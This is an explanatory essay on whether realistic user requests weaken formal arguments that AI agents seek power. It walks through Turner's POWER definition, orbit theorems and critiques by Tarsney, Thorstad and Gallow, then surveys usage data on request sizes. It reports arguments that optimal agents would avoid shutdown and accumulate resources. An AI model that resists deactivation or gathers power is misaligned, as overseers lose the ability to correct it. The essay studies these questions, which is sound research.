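# Do realistic user requests weaken the case that AI agents seek power?

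## What is formal power, and where do the goals come in?

In AI safety, power-seeking is an AI agent's tendency to gain or keep resources, access and freedom of action because these help it reach whatever goal it has. An AI agent is a system that carries out plans in the world as well as producing text. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a common kind, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software executes the plan and adjusts it as results come in. The worry about such agents rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or acquiring money and computing power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out this idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 2012. An agent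 trying to prove a mathematical conjecture could use more computers, and so could an agent trying to sell shoes. If both also have reason to stop people from switching them off, an AI system could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a malicious goal.

The early arguments that AI agents seek power were informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) expressed the idea mathematically. It defines an agent's power in a situation as how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. Someone has to choose which goals to include in that average and how much weight to give each one.

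### States, rewards and value

The definition uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards). A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. When an assistant program is buying a train ticket, for example, the timetable may be open, the basket may hold a seat, or the customer may have a ticket. At each step the assistant takes an *action*, such as choosing a seat or paying. The next state depends only on the current state and that action, possibly with some chance involved. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state.

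The model so far has no goal. Turner and colleagues deliberately keep the goal separate from the states, actions and transitions, which stay fixed. They represent it as a *reward function* R, a rule that gives each state a number. For the ticket request, R could be 1 in every state where the customer holds the right ticket and 0 in all the others. Many requests fit this pattern. If the customer cares about price, R could fall as the fare rises. For an instruction such as "don't use my work card", the states must also record which card the assistant used, since R gives numbers only to states.

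Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount rate* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. The *optimal value* of a state, V∗(s), is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state under one reward function. With γ = 0.9, the state in which the customer already has the ticket is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If buying takes two steps, the starting state is worth 8.1, because the same rewards begin two steps later. If the assistant has no means of payment and no way of getting one, the starting state is worth 0. A payment card therefore raises the starting state's value from 0 to 8.1, although R gives no reward for having a card. The card would not change that value if the request were to look up the departure time.

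One can also compute optimal value in two stages. First, one lists how often each policy takes the agent to each state, discounting later visits. Then one multiplies each state's visits by its reward, adds up the results for each policy, and keeps the highest total. The list depends only on the environment, so the reward function matters only for choosing the best entry.

### The definition

Turner and colleagues write formal power in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word:

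POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

The E stands for an expected value, or weighted average, over a distribution of reward functions. One draws a reward function, works out the best the agent could do under it from state s, and averages the results over many draws. Because each reward function gets its own best policy before the averaging, a state scores well if it is a good place from which to pursue whichever goal is drawn.

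The other two parts are corrections. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front corrects for the discounted total, which usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, a state that gives a reward of ½ at every step is worth 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. After R(s) is subtracted, the remaining discount weights sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse turns the total into an average reward per future step. The example state then scores ½ at either value of γ. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

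This follows a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money counts as power because it helps achieve many goals, and a person in restraints has little power because they can't achieve most goals. One action counts as more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

Optimal value assumes an agent that always finds the best policy, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy, any given reader buys the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be strange to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead. This difference matters for real systems, but the goals play the same role, since the variant also averages over a distribution of reward functions.

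That distribution can be interpreted in more than one way. Turner and colleagues often treat it as an observer's beliefs about an agent whose reward function is unknown, and the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the formula using "credences", or degrees of belief, instead of the distribution. It could equally be a *request distribution*, which describes how often each kind of request reaches an AI system, with each request written as a reward function. The formula is the same in both cases, but the probabilities that go into it may be very different.

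### Two rooms and an off switch

A small environment from Turner and colleagues illustrates the calculation. An agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, and the other two lead to separate rooms, left and right. The agent can never leave any of the three once it enters. Past its entrance, the right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either for good or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of its two states. If it prefers the other, it has to keep leaving that state and returning.

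Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. In the shutdown state the agent receives the same reward forever, and one draw averages ½, so shutdown has a POWER of ½. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages ⅔, so either state there has a POWER of ⅔. The left-hand room has a POWER in between, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers the awkward state can occupy it only every other step.

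Every state has the same average reward, so the right-hand room scores higher only because the agent can choose after the rewards are known. A third place to stay would raise the figure to ¾ and a fourth to ⅘, so each extra option adds less than the one before. POWER can never exceed the average value of the highest reward in the environment, and Turner and colleagues show that a state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and stay there.

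The entrance to the right-hand room also scores 2/3, since the agent can move from it to either of the two places to stay. By the definition, going right therefore seeks more power than shutting down. But a particular agent may still shut down. Thorstad imagines one that values the shutdown state at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2 each and the two on the right at 1 each. This agent shuts itself down, and the average over other reward functions does not affect its choice.

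### Changing the requests

People who make requests favor some states over others, which the uniform draw does not reflect. Suppose a share w of the weight goes to a single request, "finish and stop", which gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else, while the remaining 1 − w stays on the uniform draw. This request could come at the end of a small job, when the work is complete and the agent only has to end the session.

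Shutdown now scores w + (1 − w)/2. The right-hand room scores 2(1 − w)/3. The new request adds nothing to this second score, because the agent cannot reach the shutdown state from that room. The two scores are equal at w = 1/7, and shutdown has the greater formal power when w is above that.

| Weight on "finish and stop" | POWER of shutdown | POWER of the right-hand room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
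| 1/7 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Being switched off can, oddly, be the more powerful position, because the definition measures how well an agent can serve the goals in the distribution. If enough of those goals call for stopping, a stopped agent serves them best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution," and they note that if the only reward function is the one that rewards shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER.

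The reversal depends on a request that actively favours stopping. Someone who wants a finished document may not care whether the agent keeps running afterwards. Such a request gives the same reward in every state, so it adds the same amount to both scores. Putting weight w on it shrinks the right-hand room's lead from 1/6 to (1 − w)/6, which is never negative. This kind of request can make extra power nearly worthless without giving an agent any reason to avoid it.

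The size of the reward matters as much as the weight. If "finish and stop" gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, the best action under it would still be to shut down, but the ranking would reverse only once w passed 5/8. If it gave a reward of 10, any weight above 1/61 would be enough. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves its optimal policies unchanged, as Turner notes in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but it changes how much that reward function contributes to an average. Averaging over requests therefore requires knowing the *worth* of each request, which is the weight that fulfilling it gets when different requests are added up on one scale. Users' words seldom specify this.

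The sensitivity also arises when no state is singled out in advance. In a case Tarsney gives, there are ten possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and the agent chooses between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome and then faces an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a quarter, leaving a one-in-twelve chance for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and nine worth 1, prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where it succeeds eleven times in twelve. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers the second, where its chance of success is one in four instead of one in nine. Which position is better therefore depends on what kinds of goals are common, even for an observer with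 no idea which outcome any agent favours. Tarsney concludes that more precise predictions need well-motivated assumptions about the distribution of agents' goals.

### What is in dispute

In his dissertation, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But people do not pick their requests at random from everything they could ask. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that what matters is what will happen given the choices AI designers actually make, and that results which assume almost nothing about designers cannot settle this. Turner and colleagues accept part of the point. They prove results about "most" ways of assigning rewards to states, but grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which counts as prior information. They add that it may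 still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

The objection from realistic requests averages over the goals that users give AI systems. Most of these requests are modest and similar, and an agent can complete them with the access it already has and then stop. Extra money, computing power or access therefore adds little value on average, so formal power gives little reason to expect agents to seek these resources.

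The average value an agent achieves depends on how much each request is worth as well as how often it comes. A few ambitious requests, such as finding a cure for a disease, may be worth more than a great many small ones and need far more resources. If so, those rare requests make up most of the expected value, and an agent does better on average by holding resources, even though few requests need them.

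## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about "most" goals?

Formal power is an average over goals, so it can rank a shutdown state above a room full of options if enough of those goals are best met by stopping. Turner and colleagues wanted to show that keeping options open tends to be the better choice, without assuming which goals an agent is likely to have. They therefore take any distribution over reward functions, rearrange it in every possible way, and base their claims about "most" goals on how many of the rearranged versions favour the action that keeps more options open.

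### Swapping the rewards

A *permutation* of the states reassigns the same rewards among them. The two-room environment has eight states: the junction, the shutdown state, and an entrance and two inner states for each room. "Finish and stop" puts a single reward of 1 in the shutdown state. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and an inner state on the right produces a different goal, under which the agent should go right and settle there. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. The orbit of "finish and stop" has eight members, one for each state that could hold the single 1.

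A distribution over reward functions has an orbit as well, because one can apply the same rearrangement to every reward function in it. Turner and colleagues compare actions by their *optimality probability*, the chance that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution. They describe the comparison as a vote. Each version of the distribution counts for whichever action has the higher optimality probability under it, and ties count for neither. Action *a* is then at least as likely to be optimal as action *b* for "most" distributions if, in every orbit,

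number of versions with P(*a*) > P(*b*) ≥ number of versions with P(*a*) < P(*b*).

They use the same kind of count to compare the formal power of two states.

This is weaker than "most" in ordinary speech, since an even split satisfies the inequality. But it is also stronger in one respect, because the inequality must hold for every starting distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single known reward function.

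### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

The proof of Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, pairs reward functions by swapping the reward of each state in the left-hand room with that of its counterpart on the right. The agent can match any sequence of states it could visit on the left with the corresponding sequence on the right. So if a reward function makes going left strictly better, the swapped one makes going right strictly better. Each version of a reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, which means at least as many versions favour right as favour left.

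Going right can be better both before and after the swap, because the agent can stay in a right-hand state whose left-hand counterpart it has to leave. Suppose that left-hand state has a reward of 1, its right-hand counterpart has 0.8, and all other states have 0. Going left earns 1 at every other step, an average of ½ per step, while going right earns 0.8 at every step once the agent arrives. After the swap, the right-hand state has the reward of 1, and the advantage of going right is even larger. Both versions favour going right, so this pair includes no case that favours going left.

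If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action tends to be optimal, and tends to lead to more formal power, at every discount rate. The proposition also requires some separation between the regions the two actions lead to. For the part about optimal actions, the agent must have no other way into either region. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase removes every future in which it is whole, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

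Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. Corollary 6.14 has a weaker requirement, but it assumes an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. For such an agent, only the places where it can end up matter. Under the corollary, if the agent could settle in more than one state, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. In the orbit of "finish and stop", one version makes shutdown the best place to end up, and four make one of the rooms best. The remaining three favour neither, because they put the reward in the junction or an entrance, where the agent cannot stay.

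The corollary implies only that an agent will tend not to stay in a given state for good, so a robot might still idle for a moment in the middle of a room. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether. From this, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

They also show that the action leading to more formal power is not always the one that is usually optimal. In one small environment with uniformly drawn rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and the other to a state with a POWER of ⅔, but the first is optimal for only a third of the reward functions and the second for two thirds. The two measures can rank actions differently because POWER depends on how much value the agent can obtain under each goal, while optimality probability depends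 only on the share of goals for which an action is optimal.

### Equal counts and unequal frequencies

The assumption that matters most for real requests is that each member of an orbit counts equally toward "most". Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They return to this point when they grant that designers' intentions are prior information.

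Counting goals equally can give a very different result from weighting them by how often they occur. Suppose an agent in the two-room environment receives only the eight requests in the orbit of "finish and stop", and that "finish and stop" makes up 72% of them while the other seven make up 4% each. If the agent cares about long-run average reward, shutdown is strictly best for 72% of requests and one of the rooms for 16%. The remaining 12% favour neither. Yet the corollary still holds. The orbit of this distribution consists of the eight ways of placing the 72%, and in the seven that the agent does not actually face, shutdown is strictly best for only 4% of requests and is less likely to be optimal than the alternatives.

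The orbit of a request to buy a train ticket includes a goal that rewards the agent for leaving the timetable open, and another that rewards it when the customer holds a ticket to the wrong city. Nobody makes these requests, but the theorems give each one the same weight as the real request. In an environment with many states, goals like these make up nearly the whole orbit.

Drawing every state's reward independently from the same distribution, as in the uniform example, is a special case. Swapping states leaves the resulting distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has one member, and a result about most of the orbit is a result about the distribution itself. The theorems are therefore most informative about distributions that treat all states alike, whereas user requests single some states out.

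### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems seldom find optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems to many decision procedures that don't. It requires only that a procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that if some setting of it leads to the smaller set of outcomes, swapping parts of that setting leads to the larger set. A setting could be a reward function or anything else that determines the choice.

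They illustrate this with a moment from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a ghost, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives under twice as many assignments as it dies under. The same holds in a weaker form for an agent that picks at random, which survives two times in three whatever the utilities are. A procedure that chooses death under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

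The paper also shows that if *n* different swaps turn each choice of the smaller set into a choice of the larger, without producing the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit favour the larger set. For unequal frequencies to reverse this result, the goals in the minority would have to be more than *n* times as common, on average, as the goals in the majority. Even if *n* is in the millions, this could happen if most of the majority are rearrangements nobody would ask for, because the majority's average frequency would then be close to zero.

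Turner and Tadepalli also allow some goals to be ruled out in advance. The theorem then counts only the versions within a set of permitted settings, but every swap used in the proof must turn one permitted setting into another. If the permitted set is the requests people actually make, many swaps will fail this condition, and if too few remain, the theorem doesn't apply. Even within the permitted set, a request made once a year counts as much as one made every second.

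Against this, they argue that useful systems will be highly retargetable. A training method that could only produce room-cleaning robots would be less useful than one that could produce robots for many tasks. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives rewards. If the only reward is for being in the starting position, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the only reward is at the end of the game, a weak algorithm fails to find it, while a strong one learns to get through the whole level. Greater ability thus makes a system easier to redirect from a goal it can meet by staying put to one that requires many steps. This is a good reason to expect that capable agents could seek power when a request calls for it, but it doesn't show how often requests do.

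Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results would be no cause for concern, including an agent whose interests match ours. For example, people might want a terrain-mapping robot to avoid being deactivated. The results also matter less if an agent can be redirected only toward different immediate actions, such as pressing one button or another, and not toward different final outcomes.

### Goals drawn in ignorance

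Tarsney asks what one could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. The agent maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree with at least three possible final outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

The agent's goals come from a distribution with three properties. It is *symmetric*, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as any rearrangement of it. This plays a similar part to counting orbit members equally. The distribution is also *regular*, meaning that it rules out no region of possible goals. And it is almost surely *non-uniform*, meaning that the agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally, which would leave it with no goal to pursue. Tarsney calls an agent whose goals are drawn this way a random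 agent.

Not every result needs it. Tarsney compares positions in four ways, and only two of them involve relabelling the outcomes.

| Comparison | The stronger position offers | A random agent's choice | Needs symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely the stronger | No |
| Interiority | A set with all the weaker one's lotteries strictly inside it | Almost certainly the stronger | No |
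| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and more | At least as likely the stronger | Yes |
| Permuted interiority | A set with a relabelled copy strictly inside it | More likely the stronger | Yes |

An example from Tarsney shows why the result for permuted inclusion is weak. One position offers a single lottery with chances of ½, ⅓ and ⅙ for three outcomes. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, with chances of ⅓, ½ and ⅙ or of ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. The second position therefore contains a relabelled copy of the first, plus an extra option. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first position, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make an agent more likely to choose the second position.

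Proposition 2, on interiority, gives the strongest result, and its proof does not depend on how the goals are weighted. The best lottery the weaker position offers lies strictly inside the stronger position's set, so an agent that moves to the stronger position can change that lottery's probabilities slightly in any direction. Unless it is indifferent among all outcomes, the agent prefers some outcome to another and gains by shifting a little probability from the worse to the better. This holds whether the agent is asked to buy a ticket, is asked to cure a disease or has a malicious goal, so a request distribution that makes any of these goals rarer cannot weaken the result.

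The condition is hard to meet, though. A lottery that gives some outcome a probability of zero lies on the edge of the set of possible lotteries, so it cannot be strictly inside any set of lotteries. Proposition 2 therefore does not apply if the agent can completely rule out even one outcome, which means guaranteeing that one of the others occurs. Many small requests look like this. For example, an assistant with a timetable open can tell the user when the train leaves, and more money or computing power would not help because its chance of success is already 1.

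Proposition 2 could still apply when success is nearly but not quite certain, but it gives only the direction of a preference, not its strength. Suppose the assistant answers correctly 999 times in 1,000, and every other outcome keeps some small probability. If Proposition 2 applies, the assistant would strictly prefer more power if gaining it had no downside. But more power could add at most 0.001 to its chance of success. If only success counts, the assistant would reject any way of gaining power that had more than a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining the task.

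Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Survival comes close to inclusion if an agent that stays alive can always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information also fits, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power fit less well, because they help with every possible end only under idealised assumptions.

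The results are more informative for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, whatever its goal. Falling slightly short of absolute power reduces expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney adds that an agent may decline such power if its prospects are already very good or if pursuing it has large downsides. In a world where many parties hold power and none can dominate, pursuing power usually brings risks and rules out some desirable lives, such as a quiet one.

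Both exceptions bear on small requests. An agent that will almost certainly deliver the ticket already has excellent prospects, and trying to dominate the world would delay the purchase and might prevent it. The same is not true of an agent with a nearly impossible task. Absolute power in this sense also does not always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

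### Random desires and better tools

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, but finds much less support for the usual worries. Gallow's imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, may care about anything, including its own actions as well as their results. For example, if its only goal is to calculate digits of π, it may dislike taking time off to gather resources. Gallow assumes that all complete histories of the world are expected to satisfy Sia equally, that each is as likely to be better than expected as to be worse by the same amount, and that we can't infer anything about how much Sia likes one history from how much it likes another.

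Under these assumptions, for any two single acts or fixed plans, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. Some biases appear when there are more options or when choices come in sequence. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts, Gallow puts the probabilities at about 38%, 33% and 29%, close to an even split. Sia also tends to preserve its present desires in many simple cases, because changed desires would lead it to make choices it now likes less.

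The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, can take only one, and cares only about which prize it gets. The first day's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia usually waits. This resembles the preference for the right-hand room. But Gallow uses a variation on Russian roulette to distinguish this bias from a desire to survive. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play and, if it survives, face another choice. If Sia settles on a whole plan in advance, it will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option.

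Gallow also gives an example that looks like an everyday request. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, it has no need to improve its mind, develop technology or hoard resources, and doing any of these would delay the delivery.

The best reply came in the online discussion of a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, where a reader pointed out that the equal odds apply to a comparison between two complete plans. The question about power is whether the best plan is likely to begin with an improvement in technology or resources. If nine out of ten equally promising plans begin that way, there is a 90% chance that the best plan does too, even though each plan is equally likely to be the best.

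The same reader described a world of a thousand numbers, in which the agent can change one number by 0.01 at each step or first improve its tools and then change numbers by 0.1. Over a million steps, improving the tools first should be the better plan for the great majority of random goals. Gallow answered that there are more plans of this kind but that they may leave more to chance, and admitted not knowing which effect would be larger. The reader then suggested making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same, which would remove both effects and still leave the better tools worth having.

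This reply works for goals that require large changes, but it is much weaker for the milk request. In the world of a thousand numbers, raising one number by 0.01 takes a single step with the original tools, so improving them first only causes delay. Raising it by 1 takes a hundred steps with the original tools and eleven with the better ones, including the step spent improving them. Which case is typical depends on the goals. A random draw over whole histories of the world favours large goals because a small request specifies almost none of the values that such a draw assigns.

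Another reader in the discussion of the draft objected to choosing goals at random. Probability can be spread over all possible goals in endless ways, and this reader considered every choice arbitrary except the distribution that actual training methods produce. The reader also rejected the assumption that the value of one history is unrelated to the value of any other, because similar worlds should have similar value. For example, a person who wants the 9:15 train will usually be nearly as happy with the 9:20.

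Elsewhere in the same discussion, Gallow reasonably asked critics of this distribution which one should replace it. Anyone who predicts an unknown agent's behaviour has to assume something about its goals, and a neutral assumption avoids attributing human wishes to a machine. Tarsney avoids part of the problem by proving results that hold for every symmetric distribution, and the interiority result needs no distribution. For an agent that carries out user requests, the distribution of those requests is a natural replacement if the agent's goals match them, and it can be checked against records of use.

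### Counting states and imagining other goals

Thorstad tests the counting method by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has a hundred states, the orbit of a goal with a single reward of 1 contains a hundred versions that favour entering it and four that favour settling in one of the rooms. The reasoning that led to shutdown avoidance then implies that most agents should go to Dreamland and stay.

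If this conclusion is right, we could easily prevent shutdown avoidance by offering agents a Dreamland. Someone who rejects it will probably argue that a sensible agent sees little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows that agents will avoid it.

Defenders of the theorems can reply that one should count the outcomes that goals distinguish, however many states the model uses. Turner and Tadepalli's version allows this, since an outcome can be a state, a whole sequence of states or the receipt of an object. If all of Dreamland is one outcome, the count is four to one against it again. This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it requires someone to say which differences goals are sensitive to. If no goal distinguishes between the four places where the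 agent can settle in the rooms, they also merge into one outcome, and the count is one to one. The majority against shutdown survives only if goals are sensitive to many differences among the things a running agent could bring about. Someone who has asked for a ticket may care about very few of those differences.

A further objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad argues that counting rearranged versions of that goal is relevant to the agent's behaviour only if it could easily have had one of them instead. In Thorstad's example, a person can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the rearrangements that favour a crime, but the person is hardly any likelier to have become a criminal. Similarly, a capable agent trained on reasonable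 data would not need much luck to end up preferring its own shutdown to disempowering humanity.

The reply depends on how an agent gets its goals. If training often produces goals that designers did not intend, some rearranged versions may be close possibilities after all, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be cause for worry. This supports considering a broad range of goals, but it does not show that all rearrangements are equally close. For an agent that follows requests, there is a more direct reply: its goal changes from one user to the next, so other goals are real rather than hypothetical. But in this case we can observe how often each goal occurs, so we no longer have a reason to count them all equally.

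Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking control of humanity. An agent with more power in the formal sense is better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems to conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What a realistic set of requests can change

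The orbit theorems cover every distribution, so data about requests cannot refute them, but the data could show that the real distribution belongs to the minority the theorems allow for. This is a real possibility whenever requests concentrate on a few states, because a permutation moves that concentration to other states. The same data would also remove the symmetry behind Tarsney's comparisons of relabelled options. If people ask for one outcome a thousand times as often as another, a position that secures the first is more useful to them than a position that secures the second, even though the two positions count as equally powerful once relabelled.

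If extra access is free and removes no existing option, an expected-utility maximiser that can ignore it does at least as well with it under every request. The agent does better in expectation if at least one request in the distribution would put the access to use. It has a reason to turn power down only if some requests favour having less of it, as "finish and stop" does, or if the power takes time or money, adds risk or requires breaking instructions.

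In practice, gaining power nearly always has such a drawback, and none of these theorems measures how large the benefit is. An agent that strictly prefers more computing power might accept a day's delay to get it, or might not accept even a second's. The delay it would accept depends on how much computing power the requests it receives require beyond what it already has.

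## How large are the requests people make of AI systems?

AI companies and outside researchers have published several large studies of what people ask AI systems to do. The studies cover how long a system worked, how many times it ran, how long a person would have needed for the same job, and how much harm a mistake could cause. These are all proxies for *resource need*, the minimum amount of money, computing, access or time a system needs to fulfil a request.

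### Questions, drafts and short errands

Most people who use AI talk to it rather than give it jobs to carry out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. Of the people with personal accounts who used either product in the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% used Codex. ChatGPT can also search the web or run code, but in the week before that date it used an outside tool for only 21.9% of messages and answered the rest with just a written reply.

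Johnston and colleagues also summarise *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues. Nearly half of the prompts in that study were for "asking", more than were for "doing", and people often used ChatGPT to look things up, learn, write and get practical advice. Many such requests resemble the question about a train's departure time, where extra resources add nothing.

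Short conversations can still have high stakes. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from the consumer website of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic drew them at random from two weeks in April and May 2026 and left out its agent products. A language model rated the stakes of each conversation by judging whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do. About a third (34%) contained no task to rate. Among the rest, 20% were private tasks with no lasting effect, 24% had moderate stakes, 44% affected outsiders or were hard to undo, and 12% had severe consequences if something went wrong.

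These ratings are rough. For each category, the team tested its instructions on ten conversations. The model at first agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, and the team revised the instructions until the model agreed every time on the same ten. Even a large error would leave many serious tasks, so people bring more than trivial matters to AI.

The finding is much weaker evidence against the claim that requests need few resources. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes of any domain, with 24% of its conversations in the top category. But a system drafting a contract needs to know the law and the facts of the deal, and controlling ten million dollars would not improve its draft. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the least serious ones, but that is still not long. A request can therefore be worth a lot and need few resources, so its value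 and its resource needs have to be estimated separately.

People in these conversations also tended to keep control of the larger aim. The model classed 72% of the conversations as led by the human with help from the AI, and only 18.2% as work the AI did mostly or entirely alone. Someone negotiating a sale might ask for a clause, then a softer version of it, but never ask the system to close the deal, so the system's goal is only to write the clause.

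Agents get longer jobs, but most of those are short too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. One turn is usually only part of what the user wants. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, a typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

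### A few very large sessions

A median doesn't show how large the largest cases are. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, measured the whole range on a commercial platform whose agents do coding, testing, data analysis, office work and automated operations. Their two-week sample contains 948,400 sessions and 11.7 million model calls. In the paper, "request" means a model call, which is a single run of the language model. An agent may need dozens of these to carry out one request in the ordinary sense.

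The median session took two model calls. One session in twenty took 76 or more, and one in a hundred took at least 250. The largest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all the calls, and the largest 10% made 67.9%. Dividing the totals gives the average size of a session in each group:

| Sessions, by number of model calls | Share of all calls | Average calls per session |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 5% | 56.1% | 138 |
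| Next 5% | 11.8% | 29 |
| Remaining 90% | 32.1% | 4.4 |

Sessions average about 12 model calls, six times the median. Most sessions are small tasks, but the largest sessions account for more than half of all model calls.

Part of this inequality arises because some users keep one session open for many jobs. Individual requests are also very unequal in size, but less so than sessions. Zheng and colleagues divide sessions into tasks, each with its own goal, and a task is closer to a user's request than a session is. Tasks that users started had a median of two calls and a 99th percentile of 39, about 20 times the median. The largest 1% of sessions were at least 125 times the median size. The median task kept the agent active for 21 seconds, and one in a hundred took 24.5 minutes or longer.

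A schedule or some other automatic trigger, rather than a message from a person, started 35.8% of tasks. These tasks involved fewer calls, with 16 at the 99th percentile. Many repeated the same job, and 88.3% of the recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour.

Repeated jobs make it unclear what to count. If a person sets up a check that runs every five minutes, that one instruction runs about 4,000 times in two weeks. Routine checks will largely make up the request distribution if every run counts, but very little of it if each instruction counts once. Weighting each session by its number of model calls would instead let the largest 5% of sessions outweigh all the others. Anyone who uses such data to calculate formal power has to choose a unit first, and that choice can affect the result as much as the data do.

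Use of OpenAI's products is similarly concentrated. Fewer than 1% of active personal users opened Codex, but it generated 16.5% of the tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write) that personal accounts received from ChatGPT and Codex combined. The average Codex user received about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average user received from ChatGPT. Codex users' requests also differ considerably from other users' requests.

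The heaviest users work at OpenAI. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's Codex agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, and the recent daily total at the 99th percentile was about 71 hours. Johnston and colleagues added together the running time of simultaneous agents, so 71 hours is equivalent to three agents working around the clock and does not mean that anyone set a 71-hour task. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point, whereas about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. The daily totals therefore combine large requests with many small ones, in unknown proportions.

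### The trend towards longer tasks

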